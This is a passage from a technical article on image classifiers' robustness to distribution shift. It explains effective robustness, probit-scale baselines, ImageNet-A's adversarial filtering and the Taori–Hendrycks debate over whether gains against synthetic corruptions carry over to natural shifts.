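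The drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure of robustness because it also depends on a model's original accuracy. Two models exactly on the ImageNetV2 line, with 60% and 80% accuracy on ImageNet, lose 13.6 and 11.4 points. The more accurate model has the smaller drop, but both have zero effective robustness because they lie on the line. On ImageNet-C, the relative corruption error had the opposite bias and favoured classifiers with lower accuracy on clean images.

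### Fitting the baseline

Taori and colleagues calculated the baseline for each shifted test set from a collection of 204 ImageNet models, in five steps:

1. They picked out 78 "standard" models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet. These had trained only on the usual ImageNet-1k images, and nobody had designed them with robustness in mind.
2. They measured each model's reference accuracy on the ImageNet classes that also occur in the shifted set, such as the 113 classes ImageNet shares with ObjectNet.
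3. They converted all the accuracies to the logit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%.
4. They fitted a straight line through the 78 points.
5. They converted the line back to percentages.

With $a$ for the slope and $b$ for the offset of the fitted line, the baseline is

$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

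The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2, with an $r^2$ of 1.00, where 1 means that every point lies on the line. The $r^2$ was 0.95 for both ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a set of video frames. It was only 0.83 for a second video set, YTBB-Robust, probably because its classes match ImageNet's poorly.

Both the models' accuracies and the fitted line are uncertain. Each model's accuracy is estimated from a limited number of images, so Taori and colleagues drew a 99.5% Clopper-Pearson interval around it, a standard interval for the share of successes in a fixed number of trials. At 70% accuracy, this interval extends about 1.3 points on either side for ImageNetV2's 10,000 images and almost four points for ImageNet-Vid-Robust's 1,109. The line would have been slightly different if they had fitted it to other standard models. To measure this variation, they drew 1,000 new samples of models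 from their collection, with repeats allowed, and refitted the line to each.

The line fitted by Recht and colleagues has 95% intervals of 1.07 to 1.19 for its slope and −26.0 to −17.8 for its offset. These uncertainties partly cancel when the line is used for prediction, because a steeper line through the same points must start lower. For a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the steepest slope and lowest offset predict 69.2%, while the flattest slope and highest offset predict 67.8%.

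Effective robustness of a point or less on ImageNetV2 therefore means little for a single model, because even models without any intervention vary by that much. In Taori and colleagues' results, an ordinary ResNet-50 lies 0.8 points below the line and GoogLeNet 1.0 point above it.

### Logit and probit scales

A straight line in plain percentages gives absurd results at the extremes. A program that picks one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random scores 0.1% on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The line predicts that it will score −20.1% on ImageNetV2, so random guessing would have an effective robustness of about +20 points.

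The logit scale avoids this because it has no upper or lower limit. It converts accuracy to the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles that ratio, and so does going from 50% to 67%, so the two steps are about equally long. The **probit** scale has nearly the same shape. It converts an accuracy $p$ to $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1) is below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

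Recht and colleagues found that their ImageNet results fitted a straight line better on the probit scale than in percentages, and they give a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose that each image has a difficulty $t$ and each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and that the probability of a correct answer is

$$\Pr[\text{correct}]=\Phi(s_j-t)$$

A classifier whose skill equals an image's difficulty classifies the image correctly half the time. Suppose also that the difficulties of the images in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

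By the definition of $\Phi$, the classifier is correct when a standard normal variable $Z$ is at most $s_j-t$, or in other words when $Z+t\le s_j$. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, and here it has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. The classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is therefore

$$\mathrm{acc}_j=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_j)=\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

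Now take two test sets with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_2^2$. The skill $s_j$ is the same in both. Solving the equation for the first set for $s_j$ and inserting the result into the equation for the second gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{j,2})=u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{j,1})+v,\qquad u=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}},\qquad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

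Neither $u$ nor $v$ depends on the classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line. If the new images are harder on average, $v$ is negative and the line is lower. If their difficulty varies more, $u$ is below 1 and the line is flatter. Recht and colleagues stress that this model only illustrates how a line could arise and is not the true explanation. The model assumes that one number describes everything about a classifier, so classifiers with the same accuracy must be equally robust.

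### The same shift costs a strong model fewer points

Suppose the new images are harder but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, so that $u=1$, and let $v=-0.4$. Every classifier's accuracy then falls by the same amount on the probit scale, but the losses in percentage points differ greatly.

| Accuracy on the old set | On the probit scale | After the shift | Accuracy on the new set | Drop | Errors multiplied by |
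|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.15 | 44.2% | 15.8 points | 1.4 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 67.1% | 12.9 points | 1.6 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.24 | 89.3% | 5.7 points | 2.1 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 1.65 | 95.1% | 2.9 points | 2.5 |

The strong classifier gets most images right by a wide margin, so a small increase in difficulty causes few new errors. The same increase causes more new errors for a classifier with 60% accuracy, because many images are already near the limit of what it can classify.

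The results on CIFAR-10.1 closely resemble this table. The best model lost 2.9 percentage points and the weakest lost 15.4, but on the probit scale they fell by similar amounts, 0.45 and 0.50. Nearly all of the better models' apparent advantage comes from measuring in percentage points. On ImageNetV2, the best model, PNASNet, fell further on the probit scale than AlexNet did (0.36 against 0.31). Whether more accurate models are more robust thus depends on the scale, which is a good reason to compare a model with others of similar accuracy.

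### How widely the line holds

The first evidence for the line came from the rebuilt test sets, which differ only slightly from the originals. *Accuracy on the Line* tested the line on larger changes, with more than 3,000 trained models. The table gives the fit on the probit scale as $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Reference set | Shifted set | Models | $R^2$ |
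|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (a second rebuild) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (the same classes, with images from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (another dataset with compatible classes) | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
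| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The models ranged from modern networks to much older methods, such as labelling an image by its nearest neighbours in the training set. On CIFAR-10.2, they all followed the same line relating accuracy on the old images to accuracy on the new ones. Changing a network's size or training settings, stopping its training early, or training it on as little as 1% of the data only moved it along this line. More training images of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on the new images only by as much as the gain on the old ones predicted.

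Training on other data sometimes moved models off the line. Networks that trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 stayed on it. But when ImageNet networks classified CIFAR-10 images directly, with their answers restricted to the relevant classes, they formed a separate line closer to equal accuracy on both sets. These networks had not trained on CIFAR-10 images, so their training should not have favoured its test set over the rebuilt one. They still did somewhat worse on the rebuilt set, which suggests that part of the drop in accuracy occurs because its images are harder for networks.

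*Accuracy on the Line* also proves that a line appears in a simplified setting. Each image consists of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The images of each class form a round cloud around a centre, and the classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread of the clouds by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. Then

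$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. The random movement hardly matters when $d$ is large, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to the one direction the classifier uses. The theorem predicts a line on which 50% on the old set means 50% on the new one. The ImageNetV2 line is clearly lower than that, so this setting leaves out something that makes the new images harder.

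### Noise and hospital images

The theorem applies only if the clouds keep their shape, and Gaussian noise changes it. Ordinary images vary much more in some respects, such as overall brightness, than in fine detail, but the noise adds the same amount of variation in every respect. It can hide fine detail while leaving coarse structure intact, and two classifiers with equal accuracy on clean images may differ in how much they rely on each.

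The linear fit was poor on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, where $R^2$ was only 0.44. With noise that varied in the same way as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. The theory does not explain every case. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that all the corruptions gave straighter lines on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but does not explain why.

The largest failure was on Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images. The shifted images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and stains and scans its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Effective robustness has no clear meaning on such a dataset because there is no line to compare against.

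### The knee on ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs covering 200 ImageNet classes. They come from labelled pictures on Flickr, iNaturalist and other websites, and include only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Choosing test images by a model's mistakes is called **adversarial filtering**.

Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-A, plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, follows two lines that meet at a sharp bend at about 76%, ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models below that accuracy score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the level of random guessing. Above it, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

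The bend comes from how the images were chosen. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) summarises Mania and Sra's explanation of the straight line, which rests on two conditions. An image must be about equally likely to appear in either test set, and a weaker model must rarely be right where a stronger one is wrong. Adversarial filtering violates the first condition by removing every image that ResNet-50 gets right. If the second condition still holds, models weaker than ResNet-50 can correctly classify almost none of the remaining images.

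Low scores on ImageNet-A therefore don't show that its photographs are hard in general. Later networks closed the gap quickly, and Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering can produce a test that is hard only for existing models. They fitted separate lines on either side of the knee, but even then effective robustness is sensitive to small errors in ImageNet accuracy. An ImageNet accuracy of 77% has a sampling error of about 0.4 points either way, and with a slope of eight this changes the expected ImageNet-A score by about three points.

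### Datasets where the two accuracies trade off

Accuracy on the shifted set can also fall as reference accuracy rises. Suppose that 90% of seabirds in the reference set appear over water and 90% of land birds over land, while only 30% of birds in the shifted set have their usual background. A classifier that uses only the background scores 90% on the reference set and 30% on the shifted set, while one that uses only the bird might score 80% on both. If we plot shifted accuracy against reference accuracy, classifiers that use both cues would fall between these two points, and a line through them slopes downwards. Researchers call a cue like the background a *spurious correlation*.

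An earlier large study had found four patterns in plots of the two accuracies, and Teney and colleagues add the last one in the table:

| Pattern across models | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, and improvements carry over |
| Vertical line | Several cues work equally well on the reference set, but not on the shifted one |
| Flat line at low accuracy | The shift is too severe for anything to carry over |
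| No clear trend | As with the vertical line, but reference accuracy varies too |
| Falling line | A cue that helps on the reference set does harm on the shifted one |

On Camelyon17, they took ten networks that differed only in the random start of their training, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals usually came with lower accuracy on the new one. The differences in accuracy on the familiar hospitals were small. The pattern became much clearer when they also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features, because these covered a wider range of accuracies.

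The choice of models can hide this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines merged into a vertical one. They also found trade-offs on four of five other datasets, one of which consists of text. On these, choosing the version with the highest reference accuracy missed the versions that did best under the shift.

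The trend can also differ between images within one test set. Teney and colleagues cite CIFAR-10-Neg, a subset of CIFAR images on which classifiers that are better overall do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches shifted test sets for such subsets and argues that the rising line often results from pooling dissimilar images. The images in its subsets also have a common meaning, which matters because a search like this will turn up some images that good models happen to miss.

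Other work describes conditions that bend or reverse the line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped curve between accuracies on different groups of images in data with spurious correlations. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks to read digits whose colour hinted at the label, with some of the training labels wrong. The line sloped downwards when the networks also learned the wrong labels, but upwards when the labels were clean or training stopped early. Wrong labels alone evidently don't reverse the line, since ImageNet has many of them and the line between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy slopes upwards.

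Researchers disagree about what the many rising lines mean. *Accuracy on the Line* treats them as a sign that progress on the usual test sets brings progress elsewhere. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that test sets with a rising line leave out the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. Both can be right about the existing test sets. They disagree about how often such harmful changes occur in practice, and a plot of accuracies on test sets that someone has already chosen cannot show this.

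### Weaker correlations on renditions and sketches

*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) found that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on some shifted test sets poorly. The study compared twelve ResNet-50 networks, each pretrained on ImageNet's images without labels by a different method, with only a final layer trained on labels. Across these networks, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on ImageNet-R's renditions, on sketches and on ImageNet-A.

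| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Renditions | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% | 61.4% | 18.9% | 19.2% | 2.3% |
| MoCo | 74.4% | 61.1% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| BYOL | 73.1% | 59.7% | 20.6% | 21.4% | 1.6% |
| SimCLR | 67.5% | 52.8% | 15.1% | 15.2% | 1.1% |
| PCL | 66.8% | 53.3% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 1.3% |

MoCo is slightly less accurate than DINO on ImageNet but 5.5 points better on renditions and 6.9 points better on sketches. Without MoCo, the correlation for renditions is still only about 0.7, so it is not the only exception. All twelve networks have the same design, so the differences must come from how they were trained. The ImageNet-A result is weaker evidence, since all twelve are below the knee and score between 1.1% and 3.3%.

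Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested 3,000 vision transformers from three groups on eight shifted sets, including ImageNet-C, renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A. Within a group, ImageNet accuracy varied by 1.4 points on average, while accuracy on the shifted sets varied by 3.8 points on average and by up to 11.85. The models' ranking on ImageNet poorly predicted their ranking on most of the shifted sets.

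This is consistent with the high $R^2$ values in *Accuracy on the Line*. A line can fit very well across models whose accuracies are 30 points apart and still be of little use for comparing models that differ by one point, because the scatter around the line is then as large as the differences along it. The transformers in each group were parts of one large trained network and inherited its weights, so they are not independent examples. Still, people usually choose between models of similar accuracy, so for sketches or renditions these studies suggest testing the candidates on such images directly.

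### Reading distance from the line as robustness

Effective robustness depends on which models count as standard. Taori and colleagues excluded models with special data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and models with extra training data. Both are now common, so another team could reasonably choose different standard models, which would change every model's score. The change would probably be small on ImageNetV2, because nearly all models are close to the line. It would not be small on the wildlife photographs, because networks pre-trained on ImageNet follow a different line from those trained from scratch. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that the correlations between several qualities of image classifiers also depend on the group of models. For example, accuracy correlates strongly with a preference for shape over texture among convolutional networks (the family that includes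 ResNet) but only weakly among transformers. For models trained on web images, some researchers use baselines with several reference test sets.

The line may also not extend to very accurate models. The best standard models that Taori and colleagues tested had an ImageNet accuracy of about 83%, and current ones reach 90%. Beyond the range of the data, the prediction depends on whether the line is straight on the probit scale or in percentages. For a model with 80% on ImageNet, a probit line through AlexNet's and PNASNet's results predicts 68.7% on ImageNetV2, almost the same as the line in percentages. For a model with 95%, the probit line predicts 89.3% and the line in percentages 85.3%. If that model scored 87% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness would be −2.3 points by the probit line and +1.7 by the line in percentages. No standard model is accurate enough to show which line is right.

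A model can have positive effective robustness and still have lower accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues found this with adversarially trained models, which learn from images with small changes calculated to cause mistakes. In one video test, a frame counts as correct only if the model also classifies the neighbouring frames correctly. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on this test. But the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so they classified fewer videos correctly than the same network with ordinary training. Small changes between frames reduced their accuracy less than they would have for ordinary models of similar accuracy, but this gain was smaller than the loss in general accuracy from adversarial training. Taori and colleagues therefore call an intervention useful only if both effective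 and relative robustness are positive.

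## Does robustness to corruptions carry over to new sources?

Corruption tests could replace the more laborious tests on new sources only if classifiers that become more robust to corruptions also became more robust to new sources. Taori and colleagues argue that they usually don't. Their argument has four steps:

1. A gain in robustness counts only if it goes beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy predicts.
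2. Counted this way, gains on corruptions barely predict gains on images from new sources.
3. The available test sets from new sources represent the changes that matter when people use a classifier.
4. A corruption score is therefore not a general measure of robustness.

Someone who expects foggy photographs can still learn something by testing a model on simulated fog. Taori and colleagues say they don't want to discourage research on corruptions. They deny only that an average over many corruptions shows how well a model copes with change in general.

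### A testbed of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings, which took about a billion predictions. The classifiers include the 78 standard models that define the baseline, 86 models with a robustness intervention, and 30 models trained on much more data than ImageNet-1k contains.

Most of the 213 settings are corruptions at different severities. The team ran nearly every corruption twice, once with the published ImageNet-C files and once with their own program, which doesn't apply the JPEG compression used in those files. They also used adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image computed to make the tested model fail. The natural test sets were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames.

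For each shift, they calculated every model's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy was above or below the baseline. They then left out the standard models and checked whether the others that had high effective robustness on synthetic shifts also had it on natural shifts. The correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for the average over all corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. A correlation of 0.24 means that effective robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

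Some of the individual models show what this means in practice. AugMix and DeepAugment are two ways of distorting training images.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 points |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.73 |
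| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50, trained on four of the corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | +0.05 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.23 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram images | 82.7% | 60.8% | +1.59 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised ResNet-50's accuracy under corruptions by almost 17 points, but raised its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only 0.7 points. The effective robustness of four ordinarily trained ResNet-50s in the same collection ranges from −0.77 to +0.31, so a change of 0.7 could easily come from differences between training runs. DeepAugment alone did better on ImageNetV2 than the combination, although it was less robust to corruptions.

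Nearly all the models are within two points of the ImageNetV2 line, so sampling error is a noticeable part of their differences. Sampling error lowers the measured correlation, but probably not enough to reduce a strong one to 0.24. On ObjectNet, which has almost twice as many usable images and a much larger drop in accuracy, the correlation with average corruption robustness was −0.01.

### Single corruptions

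A few corruptions might predict natural robustness even if the average over many does not. Taori and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for each corruption. The table gives some of the correlations for the ImageNet-C versions. Cells with two numbers show one for each of the two video test sets. The averages differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate calculation.

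| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Neighbouring video frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Average over adversarial attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.84, 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56, 0.39 | 0.22, 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46, 0.41 | 0.26, 0.16 | 0.13 |
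| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65, 0.48 | 0.26, 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40, 0.34 | 0.71, 0.62 | 0.07 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04, −0.03 | −0.64, −0.60 | 0.04 |

No single corruption predicts robustness on all the natural test sets. Brightness and saturation are the best predictors for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, while noise and compression are best for neighbouring video frames.

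Even the higher correlations are not very stable. When the brightness corruption came from Taori and colleagues' own program instead of the ImageNet-C files, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.34 on ImageNetV2 and from 0.48 to 0.11 on ObjectNet.

Training a model to cope with brightness changes does not make it more robust on new photographs either. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, and one trained on altered saturation had −0.27, both within the range of ordinary ResNet-50s. The correlation may arise because some other factor, such as more varied training data, helps models with both brightness changes and new photographs.

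### Video frames

The video test sets are ImageNet-Vid-Robust, with 1,109 main frames, and YTBB-Robust, with 2,530 frames from YouTube videos. Reviewers had checked that the object stays in view, belongs to the right class and is not very blurry. Taori and colleagues scored models on each set in two ways. The first score uses only the main frames, as photographs from a new source. The second also includes up to 20 frames near each main frame that people see as similar to it, and a model fails if it gets any of these frames wrong.

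On the main frames, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.61 with robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 with robustness on YTBB-Robust. Both correlations are much higher than the one on ImageNetV2, and some interventions brought real gains. The table shows results on the main frames of YTBB-Robust for ResNet-50s trained on corrupted images.

| Training images | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
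|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | +5.4 points | +6.3 points |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression | +4.8 | +5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Pixelation | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| Greyscale | +6.9 | +1.8 |

Training on compressed images made this network more than six points more accurate on real video frames. This may be because online video is also compressed, but Taori and colleagues do not identify the cause. The gains did not appear consistently on the other natural sets. The YTBB-Robust baseline also fits its models less closely than the baselines for the other sets do, so effective robustness is less certain there.

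On neighbouring frames, robustness to adversarial attacks was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.70. This makes sense because neighbouring frames also differ only slightly. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s had negative relative robustness on both video sets, although the average loss on YTBB-Robust was only 0.7 points. Adversarially trained models also perform poorly when contrast changes, which probably explains why fog and contrast have strongly negative correlations in this test.

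*Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under changes of colour. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5, and think the difference arose partly because the earlier study didn't fully account for ordinary accuracy. A more accurate model tends to do better on both video frames and recoloured photographs, so the two scores rise together even if neither kind of robustness affects the other. In one of their examples, training on altered saturation cut a model's loss of accuracy under saturation changes from 12% to 1%, but its loss on neighbouring video frames fell only from 19% to 18%.

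### Extra training data

More training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural test sets, but the gains were small and uneven. The largest gain on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 points, from a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model tested, used 300 million Google images and lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 that the baseline predicts. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google dataset was slightly below the baseline, as were all five models in one family trained on the full ImageNet database.

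To study the effect of quantity alone, the team trained networks on subsets of ImageNet-1k, cutting the number of images per class by a factor of up to 32 or the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the line. This matches the results on CIFAR-10 and suggests that the gains from larger collections may depend on what they contain.

### New test sets in reply

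Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, dispute the claim that progress on corruptions fails to carry over to new sources. They object that earlier natural test sets changed many unspecified things at once, and they built four new test sets.

**ImageNet-R** contains renditions of objects, such as paintings and drawings, which ImageNet's annotators had to reject because their instructions allowed only photographs. The team searched mainly Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" and "toy". Workers on Mechanical Turk picked out the correct images, and graduate students checked their choices. The set also includes line drawings from an earlier collection of sketches. The team chose classes that have many renditions and are not too easy to confuse. Few people, for example, could tell a Norwich terrier from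 a Norfolk terrier in a cartoon.

Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, found by adding the word "blurry" to class names in Flickr searches. It can be used to test whether accuracy under ImageNet-C's simulated blur predicts accuracy under real blur.

**StreetView StoreFronts** contains pictures of shops and other businesses from Google's street photographs, in 20 classes such as bakery, pharmacy and car wash. The labels come from Google Maps listings. The networks trained on 200,000 pictures that a new camera system took in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. Each test set differed from the training pictures in camera, year or country, with the other two unchanged.

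**DeepFashion Remixed** contains pictures of clothing. Its test sets vary the garment's size in the picture, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.

### DeepAugment and AugMix

The team also introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training images with other neural networks. They took two networks, one for compressing pictures and one for increasing their resolution, and damaged them at random, for example by setting some of their numbers to zero or reversing their signs. They then passed every training image through these networks. The distorted images still show the same objects, but with strange colours and textures. The classifier trained on the clean and distorted images together. A version that used an untrained network full of random numbers worked about as well.

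AugMix, an earlier method, combines simple edits such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. Neither method uses the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so both follow the benchmark's rule against training on them.

The table compares versions of ResNet-50. The first column gives the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. The other columns give error rates, and the ordinary photographs cover only the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. The networks tested on storefronts were trained separately on storefront images.

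| Training | ImageNet-C | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Real blur | Storefronts, North America | Storefronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 58.7% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 8.1% | 62.1% | 56.9% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 69.3 | 8.9% | 58.5% | 56.7% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54.4% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
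| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 7.5% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 8.0% | 53.2% | 51.7% | not reported | not reported |

DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs hardly changed, so higher general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Methods developed for corruptions can therefore also help on unmodified images.

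The results on real blur support the same conclusion. The methods that reduced error on ImageNet-C's simulated blur also reduced it on blurry photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a good guide to real corruptions. But the gain was smaller on real blur. With both methods, error fell from 65% to 45% on simulated blur, but only from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blur. The real-blur test used 1,000 photographs, so differences of two or three points between methods may be due to chance.

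On the storefront images, pictures from the old camera or from earlier years raised the ordinary network's error by less than two points, but pictures from France roughly doubled it. None of the methods helped much with the French images. AugMix reduced the error by 1.3 points in France and 0.6 in the United States, while DeepAugment made both slightly worse. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that differences in building styles and shop design explain the French results. The signs are also in French, which a network doesn't learn to read from distorted images of American shops. The team could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days, so they tested only data augmentation. Larger networks or other training data might have done better.

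On the clothing pictures, too, the methods improved accuracy under the shifts by little more than they improved ordinary accuracy.

Hendrycks and colleagues also write that their method outperforms a model trained on a thousand times more labelled data. This is true on ImageNet-C, where a ResNeXt-101 scored 44.5 with DeepAugment and AugMix and 51.7 with training on a billion Instagram images (lower is better). On renditions, the Instagram model did far better, with an error of 24.2% against 47.9%. Instagram probably contains many drawings and toys, so renditions may not be new to that model.

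### Renditions in the larger testbed

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their testbed and confirmed the gain on renditions. With DeepAugment and AugMix, effective robustness was 10.2 points for ResNet-50 and 11.2 for ResNeXt-101. They found no gain from DeepAugment on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. On the main video frames, DeepAugment helped about as much as training on several corruptions did.

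Other methods also worked on renditions. The best model with extra training data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points, though several others with extra data had none. An adversarially trained network with layers that remove noise had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, and its accuracy on renditions was 5.7 points higher than that of its ordinary version.

Across all the non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on renditions was only 0.35, but it was 0.76 among models with interventions other than adversarial training or extra data. A corruption score may therefore be a fair guide for choosing between methods like AugMix and DeepAugment if the classifier will have to recognise drawings and toys. Taori and colleagues singled out the smaller group after seeing a trend in the plot, so the 0.76 needs confirmation on new models.

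### What the two sides dispute

Part of the disagreement is about how strong the original claim was. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against the hypothesis that robustness interventions cannot help with natural shifts, which they attribute to an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper. A single natural test set on which an intervention helps is enough to refute that hypothesis, but it is compatible with the published version's claim that there is "often little to no transfer". Both groups find that no intervention helps everywhere, and they recommend testing on several kinds of shift.

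They differ more on how to group shifts. Taori and colleagues separate modified images from unmodified ones, while Hendrycks and colleagues group shifts by which features of the picture change. DeepAugment changes textures and fine detail but keeps the object, its pose and its surroundings. A network trained this way should rely less on texture, which helps with an embroidered dog or a blurry one. But this training does not prepare it for a chair lying on its back, as in ObjectNet, or for a French bakery. Much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 occurs because the new images are harder to match to their labels, and changing the texture of training images is unlikely to help.

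This grouping explains more of the results than the division into synthetic and natural, but it doesn't fit perfectly. Dünkel and colleagues point out that ImageNet-R also contains large changes of shape and perspective, so texture may not account for the whole gain. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), which adapts classifiers while they are in use, instead puts drawings and toys in the same category as new sources. It contrasts ImageNet-C's low-level changes with "high-level shifts in rendition and source distribution".

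The weakest step in Taori and colleagues' argument is therefore the assumption that their natural test sets represent the changes that matter, since which changes matter depends on the user. For an animal shelter, the blur in Real Blurry Images and the odd angles and household clutter in ObjectNet all matter, but a corruption score is informative only about the blur. The conclusion that a corruption score is not a *general* measure of robustness doesn't need that assumption, though. It needs only one important shift that the score fails to predict, and the storefronts in France are a good candidate.

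### Which models leave the line

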